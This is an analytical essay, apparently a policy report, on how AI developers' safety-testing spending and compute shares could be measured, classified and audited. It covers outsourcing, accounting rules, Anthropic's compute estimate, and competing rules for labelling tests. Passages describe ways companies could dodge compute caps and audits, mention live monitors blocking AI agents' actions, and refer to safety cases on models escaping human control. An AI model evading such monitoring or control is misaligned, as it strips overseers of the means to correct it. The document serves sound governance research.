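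Outside testers spent another $4 million, bringing the total to $24 million, so someone with full access to the developer's books would see only 83% of the spending on testing. The developer's safety share rightly excludes this outside money, so it doesn't measure how thoroughly the models have been tested. A developer that attracts a lot of public testing may have better-tested models than a rival that spends more.

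Adding the outside testers' costs could also count the same computing twice. If a non-profit's $4 million included $500,000 of free access to the developer's models, and the developer had already counted the chips that provided it, the $24 million would count that computing twice. The two organisations would probably also record different amounts for the access, because a non-profit is likely to value it at the price customers pay, while the developer records the cost of running the chips.

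Outside analysts face the same difficulty when they use broader categories. The research group Epoch AI sorts AI companies' spending into R&D computing, other computing, staff and everything else. Under this scheme, this bill would become $5 million of R&D computing (if all the computing was for R&D), $6 million of staff costs and $9 million of "other". Epoch AI couldn't separate even staff costs for Anthropic, whose figures came from press reports before the prospectus.

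### How outsourcing distorts the count

Headcounts leave out more people than the dollar figures suggest, because outside workers may earn far less than a developer's employees. If each employee on the testing team costs $500,000 a year, $6 million pays for 12. At $12.50 an hour, the rate in OpenAI's old contracts with Sama, the $4 million for the labelling firm would buy 320,000 hours, or the work of about 160 people for a year. A headcount of employees would therefore leave out about 93% of the people doing the testing, though probably a smaller share of the useful testing, since most of the outside workers would be doing simpler work.

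Developers are also hard to compare by headcount. Suppose a second developer pays the same $20 million for the same tests but employs only 4 testers, because it leaves more of the work to a specialist company. Judged by headcount, it would seem to do a third as much testing as the first. If regulators or the public used that measure, the second developer could improve its figure by bringing the work in-house, even if the specialist company was more skilled and more independent.

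Outsourcing can also make a safety share look too high. A developer with 5,000 employees, of whom 250 work on safety, has a safety share of 5% by headcount. If it outsources 1,000 customer-support jobs, its share rises to 6.25%, although its safety team hasn't grown.

A developer can overstate its safety spending by even more when it counts contractors' bills. A labelling firm hired for red-teaming often does ordinary product work too, such as rating answers for clarity or writing training examples. Suppose the $4 million of red-teaming is part of a $100 million contract, and the developer labels the whole contract as safety work because the raters also mark harmful answers. Its reported safety spending would rise from $20 million to $116 million, nearly six times the correct figure, although most of the extra money would have gone towards improving the product.

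Even the $4 million may be too much to count as safety spending, since developers also train models on attack data. If the developer used three-quarters of the data only for general training, $3 million of that amount would not be a safety cost. A reasonable safety total would then be $17 million, and the reported $20 million would be about 18% too high.

Counting only employees will nearly always understate the testing work, while including every contract with some connection to safety could overstate it many times over. A developer can avoid both errors by recording how it uses contractors' work and splitting each large contract accordingly.

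### What the new US rule would reveal

A new US accounting standard, ASU 2024-03, will require public companies to break down their expenses in more detail. The Financial Accounting Standards Board issued it in November 2024. It applies to financial years that begin after 15 December 2026, so companies that use the calendar year must first apply it in their annual reports for 2027.

The rule requires a note that divides each main expense line into certain kinds of cost. For an AI developer, the important ones are employee compensation, depreciation of equipment, and amortisation, the equivalent for intangible assets such as software. The company has to describe any remaining costs in words, but it doesn't have to say how much it spent on safety or testing.

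If the developer recorded the whole $20 million as R&D, the $6 million for staff would be included in employee compensation, along with the pay of everyone who works on making models more capable. If the developer owned its chips, most of the $5 million for computing would probably appear as depreciation. If it rented them from a cloud company, the $5 million would probably be included with the $9 million for outsiders in the remainder of R&D expense.

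The rule could still provide a useful clue. If employee compensation fell from 40% to 25% of a developer's R&D costs, analysts could reasonably ask whether work had moved to contractors, although higher spending on chips would also lower the percentage. They would learn how much the developer spent on testing only if it published the figure voluntarily or a rule specifically required it to.

### Concealment and ordinary grouping

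A developer whose accounts have no line for testing is not necessarily hiding the cost. Companies group their costs because a list of every contract would be unreadable, and accounting rules allow them to combine small amounts. A testing bill of $20 million would be about 0.06% of what Anthropic spent on its operations in the first nine months of 2026.

Much larger payments can also be hard to find in company accounts. Strauss and O'Reilly report that more than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but that Anthropic doesn't disclose how much it pays each company or earns through each. They want the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share sales, to use its power to request more information. If payments that presumably run to billions of dollars aren't listed separately, the lack of a separate entry for a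 $3 million contract with a testing company isn't suspicious.

The SEC could in principle ask about safety spending as well. Its main concern is what investors need to know, so the small size of testing costs would count against such a request. A reasonable argument for asking is that Anthropic presents its commitment to safety on the cover of its prospectus, and some investors may be buying shares partly for that reason. Strauss and O'Reilly expect the filing to set a precedent for other AI companies that go public, so if Anthropic published its testing costs, its competitors might find it harder to leave theirs out.

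Concealment means that a company publishes figures it knows will mislead people, or withholds something it has a duty to disclose. Suppose a developer announces that safety work makes up 10% of its spending, but the figure includes a large product-labelling contract that its own managers treat as a product cost. The announcement would be deceptive even if every number in the audited accounts were correct, because auditors may never look at the safety share.

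If a developer's safety share rises from 6% to 9% in the year it starts counting contractors, the increase may be honest, and the new method may well be better. The developer can show whether the share really grew by recalculating the previous year's figure in the same way. If that figure also comes to 9%, the share hasn't grown, and a developer that knew this but still advertised the increase would be misleading the public.

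## Rules for sorting tests into safety or capabilities

A developer can publish the share of its work that goes to safety by measuring compute instead of money. Anthropic did so on 17 September 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, the company estimated that safety work took about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July, and that AI-driven research took about 12%. The two figures may overlap, because an AI agent can also do safety research.

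Anthropic had no record of compute by workload from which to take the 6%. Gan quotes its investor filing, which says the company plans and assesses compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". The 6% is an estimate based on best-effort labels for that one week. EconoTimes reports it as a single number, so readers can't tell from the figure whether it includes dangerous capability evaluations.

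Anthropic also warned readers not to treat the share as a measure of its total safety effort. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company said that safety research usually needs much less compute than training a frontier model. For example, if 200 of a developer's 1,000 researchers work on safety, and each of the other 800 uses four times as much compute as a safety researcher, safety researchers make up 20% of the staff but use only 5.9% of the compute.

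Some protective work may not appear in the 6% because it is part of running the company's systems rather than research. In August, Anthropic's live monitor checked more than a billion decisions by AI agents and blocked roughly one in 47,000, IT之家 reports. The week in July ended a day before OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face break-in, an announcement that led Anthropic to search its own test records. A week in August might have given a different share. Anthropic expects its figures to change if developers coordinate a slowdown, and plans to have embedded outside evaluators monitor the figures.

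A finer classification looks feasible. To estimate how much of its research Claude leads, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July records and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels. Claude then studied how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude grader rated the degree of automation. The company could presumably use a similar list to pick out dangerous capability tests, but it would still have to tell the grader what makes a test count as safety work.

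### Purpose, effect or decision

There are at least three plausible rules:

- Under a purpose rule, a test is safety work if the developer runs it to find or reduce a danger.
- Under an effect rule, a test is capabilities research if it helps to make models more able, even if it also makes them safer.
- Under a decision rule, a test is safety work if the developer has tied its result to a stated action that would lower the risk, such as adding a filter or delaying a release.

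Advocates of the effect rule published versions of it in November 2026. The purpose rule was written in this exact form for comparison, though it resembles how statisticians classify environmental spending. The decision rule was also written for comparison, and it turns advice about designing tests into a rule for sorting them. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, for example, recommends naming the decision first.

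Here is how four imaginary tests would come out:

| Test | Purpose rule | Effect rule | Decision rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking a new filter, with the launch on hold until the filter passes | Safety | Safety | Safety |
| Spending months on agent software for a hacking test that decides who may use the model | Safety | Capabilities | Safety |
| Repeating an old biology test every three months, with no planned response | Safety | Probably safety | Not counted |
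| Measuring programming skill to choose between two training methods | Capabilities | Capabilities | Capabilities |

The effect rule is stricter than the decision rule on the hacking test but more lenient on the biology test, so a developer can't satisfy everyone by adopting one strict definition.

### The case for going by purpose

The purpose rule is the easiest to apply because a manager knows why a team is running a test and can label it the same day. Testers can also elicit as much ability as possible without worrying that a more thorough test will stop counting as safety work.

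Gan mentions two existing promises in this form, both of which describe the work by its aim. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to aligning superintelligent AI with human intentions. In 2024 Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

But outsiders can't see a developer's aims. OpenAI presented its hacking tests as a way to choose safeguards before a release, although the main model in the July incident was a prototype the company did not intend to release. A developer that sincerely believes its whole business makes AI safer could also call almost anything safety work.

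Technical monitoring doesn't help much with telling safety tests from capabilities tests. Gan cites research that found cloud providers can see whether a customer is training a model or running a finished one. But a safety team measuring hacking ability and a product team trying to improve it may both spend most of their time running the model on the same tasks.

### The effect rule and compute disclosures

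Larsen and Dean avoid the question of motive because the purpose of their rule is to get AI companies to move compute out of capabilities research and into safety research and serving customers. They estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities research from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion" by a year. They use this term for the very rapid progress that could follow once AI takes over AI research.

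Enforcing such a cap requires knowing what the chips are used for, so the proposal begins with verified compute disclosures. These are regular reports on how a company uses its compute, checked by an outside auditor.

Larsen and Dean want each company to keep a database of every job run on its chips. For a research job, the entry would list the owner, the chips and hours used, the code and data, and links to any jobs that it started or that started it. When staff or their agents use a model inside the company, the entry would list the model, the amount of text, usually a transcript, and whether the output feeds into training. The last item would be especially useful for tests of dangerous capabilities, because the log should make it possible to see if a developer trained its next model on successful transcripts from a hacking test.

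The company would then convert compute from its different chips into a common unit, and AI and human reviewers would sort the jobs. They would follow a strict rule that counts compute as capabilities if it has "any positive capabilities effects", even when the work also helps safety. Read literally, this rule would cover almost every dangerous capability evaluation, since even a routine one may teach engineers something about the model.

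The more detailed categories are less strict. Larsen and Dean count evaluations as internal inference, which is the company's own use of its models. It also includes coding agents for staff and the practice attempts that models make during reinforcement learning. The company would divide internal inference into capabilities and safety, and the safety part could include anything without "significant" effects on capabilities. By that definition, a quick run of a familiar test would be safety work, but a long effort to invent better agent software would not.

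Running a misuse classifier has its own category. Red-teaming one would probably count as non-capabilities research, because it teaches the developer little about making a model more capable. But if an outside evaluator tested a model through the same service customers use, the work might be logged as serving customers.

Larsen and Dean illustrate a disclosure with invented figures, before and after a company moves compute away from capabilities:

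| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research, including customer data used in training | 66% | 20% |
| Non-capabilities research | 4% | 11% |
| Misuse classifiers | 4% | 11% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Excluding the customer data, capabilities research initially takes 64% of compute and non-capabilities research takes 4%. Non-capabilities research is therefore 5.9% of research compute (4/68), which is very close to Anthropic's estimate. Afterwards, its share of research compute is about 37%.

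Larsen and Dean admit that they have no precise definition of capabilities research. They think the exact wording matters little as long as a company can't get large capability gains out of compute it has labelled as something else. That is reasonable for a cap but less so for a safety share, because the safety figure is so much smaller. If a company moved one percentage point of its compute from capabilities research (64%) to non-capabilities research (4%), the first would shrink by less than 2%, while the second would grow by a quarter.

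### Why false positives are the safer mistake

In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want a definition under which restricting the covered activities would slow AI progress substantially, even if companies renamed or rearranged their work to escape it. They also want reasonable experts to mostly agree on how to apply the definition.

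A definition that treats everything an AI company does as capabilities work would pass all these tests, but Westover and Sheffield want a narrower one. They would like companies to be able to use their remaining compute for safety, and they value outside access to models because it spreads both power and information about what models can do.

They still prefer false positives, meaning harmless work classified as capabilities research, because of how companies would respond to a cap. If a rule wrongly covers a safety project, the company has to fit that project under the cap, and the loss is limited to work of that kind. If a rule wrongly exempts a capabilities project, the company can keep expanding it and may move similar work into the same exemption, so a small error in the definition could undo much of the slowdown.

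Their definition allows "narrow safety activities" to be excluded from the capabilities total, although they would consider dropping this exemption if it made the rule too hard to apply. Red-teaming a filter fits the exemption well. A dangerous capability evaluation that needs new elicitation methods is a doubtful case, and a reviewer who would rather overcount capabilities research than undercount it would presumably include it.

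The same preference does more harm when a regulator sets a minimum safety share. A developer would get no credit for its most thorough danger tests, and would save money by running weaker ones that still counted. Westover and Sheffield aren't trying to measure safety effort, so this objection applies only to borrowing their definition for that purpose.

They also treat activities that need little compute as negligible. Many dangerous capability tests would qualify, since AISI's long hacking attempts cost about $10 each on average. Mislabeling such a test would barely affect the pace of AI development, but it could still change the share of spending counted as safety, because staff, contractors and prizes often cost more than the compute.

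These proposals are not entirely independent. Larsen commented on a draft by Westover and Sheffield, and Westover also writes for the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published Larsen and Dean's proposal. Because the proposals come from a small circle of people, their agreement is weaker evidence than if several groups had reached the same rule separately.

### How auditors would check the labels

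Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic called compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. Chips are certainly easier to count than good ideas, but an auditor also needs to know what the chips were used for.

In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) divides the auditor's work into confirming that the company used its visible compute as it claims and confirming that it has no hidden compute.

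An auditor looking for hidden compute starts by comparing the chip-hours available with those accounted for. A data centre with 100,000 chips has 33.6 million chip-hours in two weeks. If the log accounts for 30 million and the company reports another 2.4 million as idle, the auditor needs an explanation for the missing 1.2 million. The auditor also needs to check the chips reported as idle, since in Larsen and Dean's example idle chips make up a larger share of the total than non-capabilities research does.

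This arithmetic fails if the work is done on another company's chips. Lifland points out that a company could use other companies' models for its own AI research. Larsen and Dean list the use of outside compute among the attacks that worry them most.

Testing contracts would give a developer a convenient way to record capabilities work as evaluation. Suppose a specialist company builds hundreds of hacking environments on its own chips and sells them to a developer, which trains its next model on them. None of the specialist's compute would appear in the developer's log, and the developer could file the invoice under evaluation. To catch this, an auditor would have to read the contracts and trace how the developer used the environments.

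Larsen and Dean also worry about a second attack, misclassification. Neither attack requires anyone to lie. A researcher choosing between two labels may, in good faith, prefer the one that leaves more room under the cap. If hundreds of researchers do this, the total could be quite inaccurate.

Larsen and Dean propose that the company expose such errors by publishing descriptions of perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects, drawn at random in proportion to their compute. If 15% of the compute labelled non-capabilities went to capabilities research, the chance that the sample includes at least one wrongly labelled project would be 1 − 0.85³⁰, or about 99%. But a short description can make elicitation research sound like ordinary testing. If readers recognised a wrong label only one time in ten, the chance of catching one would fall to about 36%.

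An auditor with access to the code, the data and the links between jobs should sort tests more accurately than a reader of summaries. Larsen and Dean believe that extra measures could keep the error to about 6%, even if companies had strong reasons to cheat. That would be accurate enough for a category that takes 66% of compute. But if the error is 6% of all compute, it is larger than the 4% that goes to non-capabilities research in their example. An audit could then confirm that a company had obeyed a cap, but not that it had done any safety research.

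They also want misreporting to have consequences. A company could start by putting the disclosure in the safety framework it publishes under SB 53, a California law on frontier AI. Later, the figures could go into financial reports, where false statements carry liability. A chief executive who might be liable for a wrong figure would have good reason to check the labels before an audit.

### When safety work also advances capability

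Under the effect rule, any gain in capability is a reason to take work out of the safety category. Gan's model suggests this is sometimes the wrong response.

In the model, safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, *S*, and the monthly risk of catastrophe is the unprotected risk multiplied by *e*^−*S*. Adding about 0.69 to *S* therefore halves all later risk. In the main version, half of all safety learning needs no dedicated compute and the other half grows with the square root of the safety share. Relative to a developer with a 5% share, one with a share *s* learns at a rate of

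½ + ½√(*s*/5%)

Doubling the share to 10% speeds up learning by about a fifth. If a developer reached 10% only by relabelling its capability tests, a regulator who trusted the figure would expect this speedup, but there would be none. Gan measures safety knowledge, *S*, by how much it lowers the risk, "not in publications or evaluation tasks", so a test that leads to no protection adds nothing to *S*, however much compute it uses.

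Gan's case for fixing compute shares early has one exception, which is safety work that also advances capability. To measure how much this exception matters, Gan considers a regulator that fixes the shares while limiting customers' loss of service and delays to new capabilities. Gan then compares the result with what a fully informed regulator would have chosen under 13 different assumptions about safety research.

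With the main limit on lost service, the fixed shares raise the probability of catastrophe by at most 0.15 percentage points compared with the informed choice in the ten cases where safety work doesn't advance capability. When safety work does advance capability, they raise it by up to 5.9 points. Finding out in advance whether safety work advances capability would eliminate this difference, but finding out whether safety research is unusually weak would not reduce it.

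The gap arises because spillover from safety work gives customers better models sooner, which offsets some of the lost service. The regulator can then require more safety research within the same limit on lost service. An informed regulator would therefore ask for more of the mixed work, whereas an effect rule that capped this work would tend to reduce it.

This doesn't refute Larsen and Dean, who aim to slow capabilities down, whereas Gan's regulator allows capabilities to advance as long as total risk falls. The numbers also depend on a scenario with a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, which Gan takes from the AI Futures Project as an assumption, not an estimate. Gan's point about what to measure depends less on that scenario. The regulator in the model already sees the compute shares correctly, but still goes wrong when it doesn't know whether the safety work advances capability.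 Correctly labeling work as "evaluation" would not supply that information.

### Tying tests to decisions

The decision rule requires the developer to put in a dated statement, before running a test, which decisions the result could change. This excludes tests that couldn't affect any decision, and the statement is easier to check than the developer's motive.

A weak statement would satisfy the rule. "If the model scores above 80%, we will review our safeguards" names an action, but the review could end with no change. A developer could also set the trigger so high that no current model would reach it. An auditor would have to decide which promises are specific enough to count, using some of the judgement the rule was supposed to avoid.

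The rule would also exclude some valuable work. When researchers first test for an unfamiliar danger, they may not know what score should worry them, let alone what to do about it. And because the rule ignores effects on capability, a developer could count a test entirely as safety work even if its main result was better agent software for the product.

"Safety-case-based pacing" is a much stronger arrangement with a similar weakness. Before deploying a model, a company has to convince outside auditors that the model will not cause harm or escape human control. If the auditors are not convinced, the company has to halt development until it has dealt with their concerns. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on contestable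 judgements under heavy pressure to say yes, and companies might carry on as before with official approval.

If that can happen when the stated action is a halt, it can also happen when the action is a review. Westover also objects that deployment is only one source of danger. Thieves could steal a company's research ideas even if the company never released a risky model. A developer could tie all its tests to launch decisions, earn full credit under the decision rule and still have poor security.

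To apply an accounting rule, an auditor would only have to check whether a developer did what it said it would, not whether the model is safe. If a model crossed the developer's own trigger and the developer took no action, the auditor could remove the test from the safety total and publish the reason. That would discourage empty promises, but it wouldn't fix triggers that are set too high.

### The rules applied to a $20 million bill

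We can compare the rules in dollars by applying them to the imaginary developer with a $20 million testing bill. Suppose it spends $1 billion a year on research, including the tests and $60 million of other safety work. Of the $20 million, $8 million pays for attacks on safeguards and $12 million for tests of what the models can do. The developer has tied all the safeguard tests and $7 million of the capability tests to stated actions.

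| Rule | Testing that counts | Total safety spending | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | $20 million | $80 million | 8.0% |
| Decision | $15 million | $75 million | 7.5% |
| Effect | $8 million | $68 million | 6.8% |

The developer does the same work in every row, but it could report nearly 18% more safety spending by switching from the effect rule to the purpose rule. If a law required a safety share of 7%, the developer would comply under the purpose and decision rules but fall $2 million short under the effect rule.

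The choice between the purpose rule and the effect rule would hardly matter for a cap on capabilities research. If everything outside the safety total counts as capabilities research, the developer spends $920 million on it under the purpose rule and $932 million under the effect rule, a difference of 1.3%. People who want to slow AI development can therefore accept a rough rule for classifying danger tests, but people who compare safety shares need a precise one.

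The spread is small here because the testing bill is only 2% of research spending. In general, if a developer spends *R* on research, *T* on tests and *O* on other safety work, and a rule counts a fraction *c* of the tests, the safety share is

(*O* + *cT*)/*R*

Changing the rule can't move the share by more than *T*/*R*, which is two percentage points in this case. The share would vary more between rules for a developer that relied more on testing. Suppose it spent $60 million on tests and $20 million on other safety work, with the same mix of tests. Its share would still be 8.0% under the purpose rule, but 6.5% under the decision rule and 4.4% under the effect rule.

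Measuring shares in compute instead of money would also change the results. Only $5 million of the testing bill pays for computing. If computing made up half of all research spending, or $500 million, the choice of rule could change a compute share by at most one percentage point. A compute share like Anthropic's 6% may therefore depend less on how tests are sorted than a share of spending would, unless the company's tests use an unusual amount of compute.

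The figures would also change once developers knew the rule. Under the decision rule, this developer could write triggers for its remaining $5 million of tests and raise its share from 7.5% to 8.0% with an afternoon's work. Under the effect rule, it could drop its most thorough capability tests and spend the money on more attacks on its filters, which would count in full. Some of those attacks might be useful, but the developer would know less about what its models can do.

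The largest uncertainty is probably in the $60 million, which the example counts as safety work under every rule. Anyone applying an effect rule consistently would apply it to this spending as well as to the tests. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and more useful, and Ren and colleagues found that scores on about half of the safety benchmarks they examined correlated closely with general capability. If half of the $60 million also advanced capability, $30 million would still count as safety work under the effect rule. Adding the $8 million of safeguard tests would bring the developer's safety share to 3.8%, compared with 8.0% under the purpose rule.
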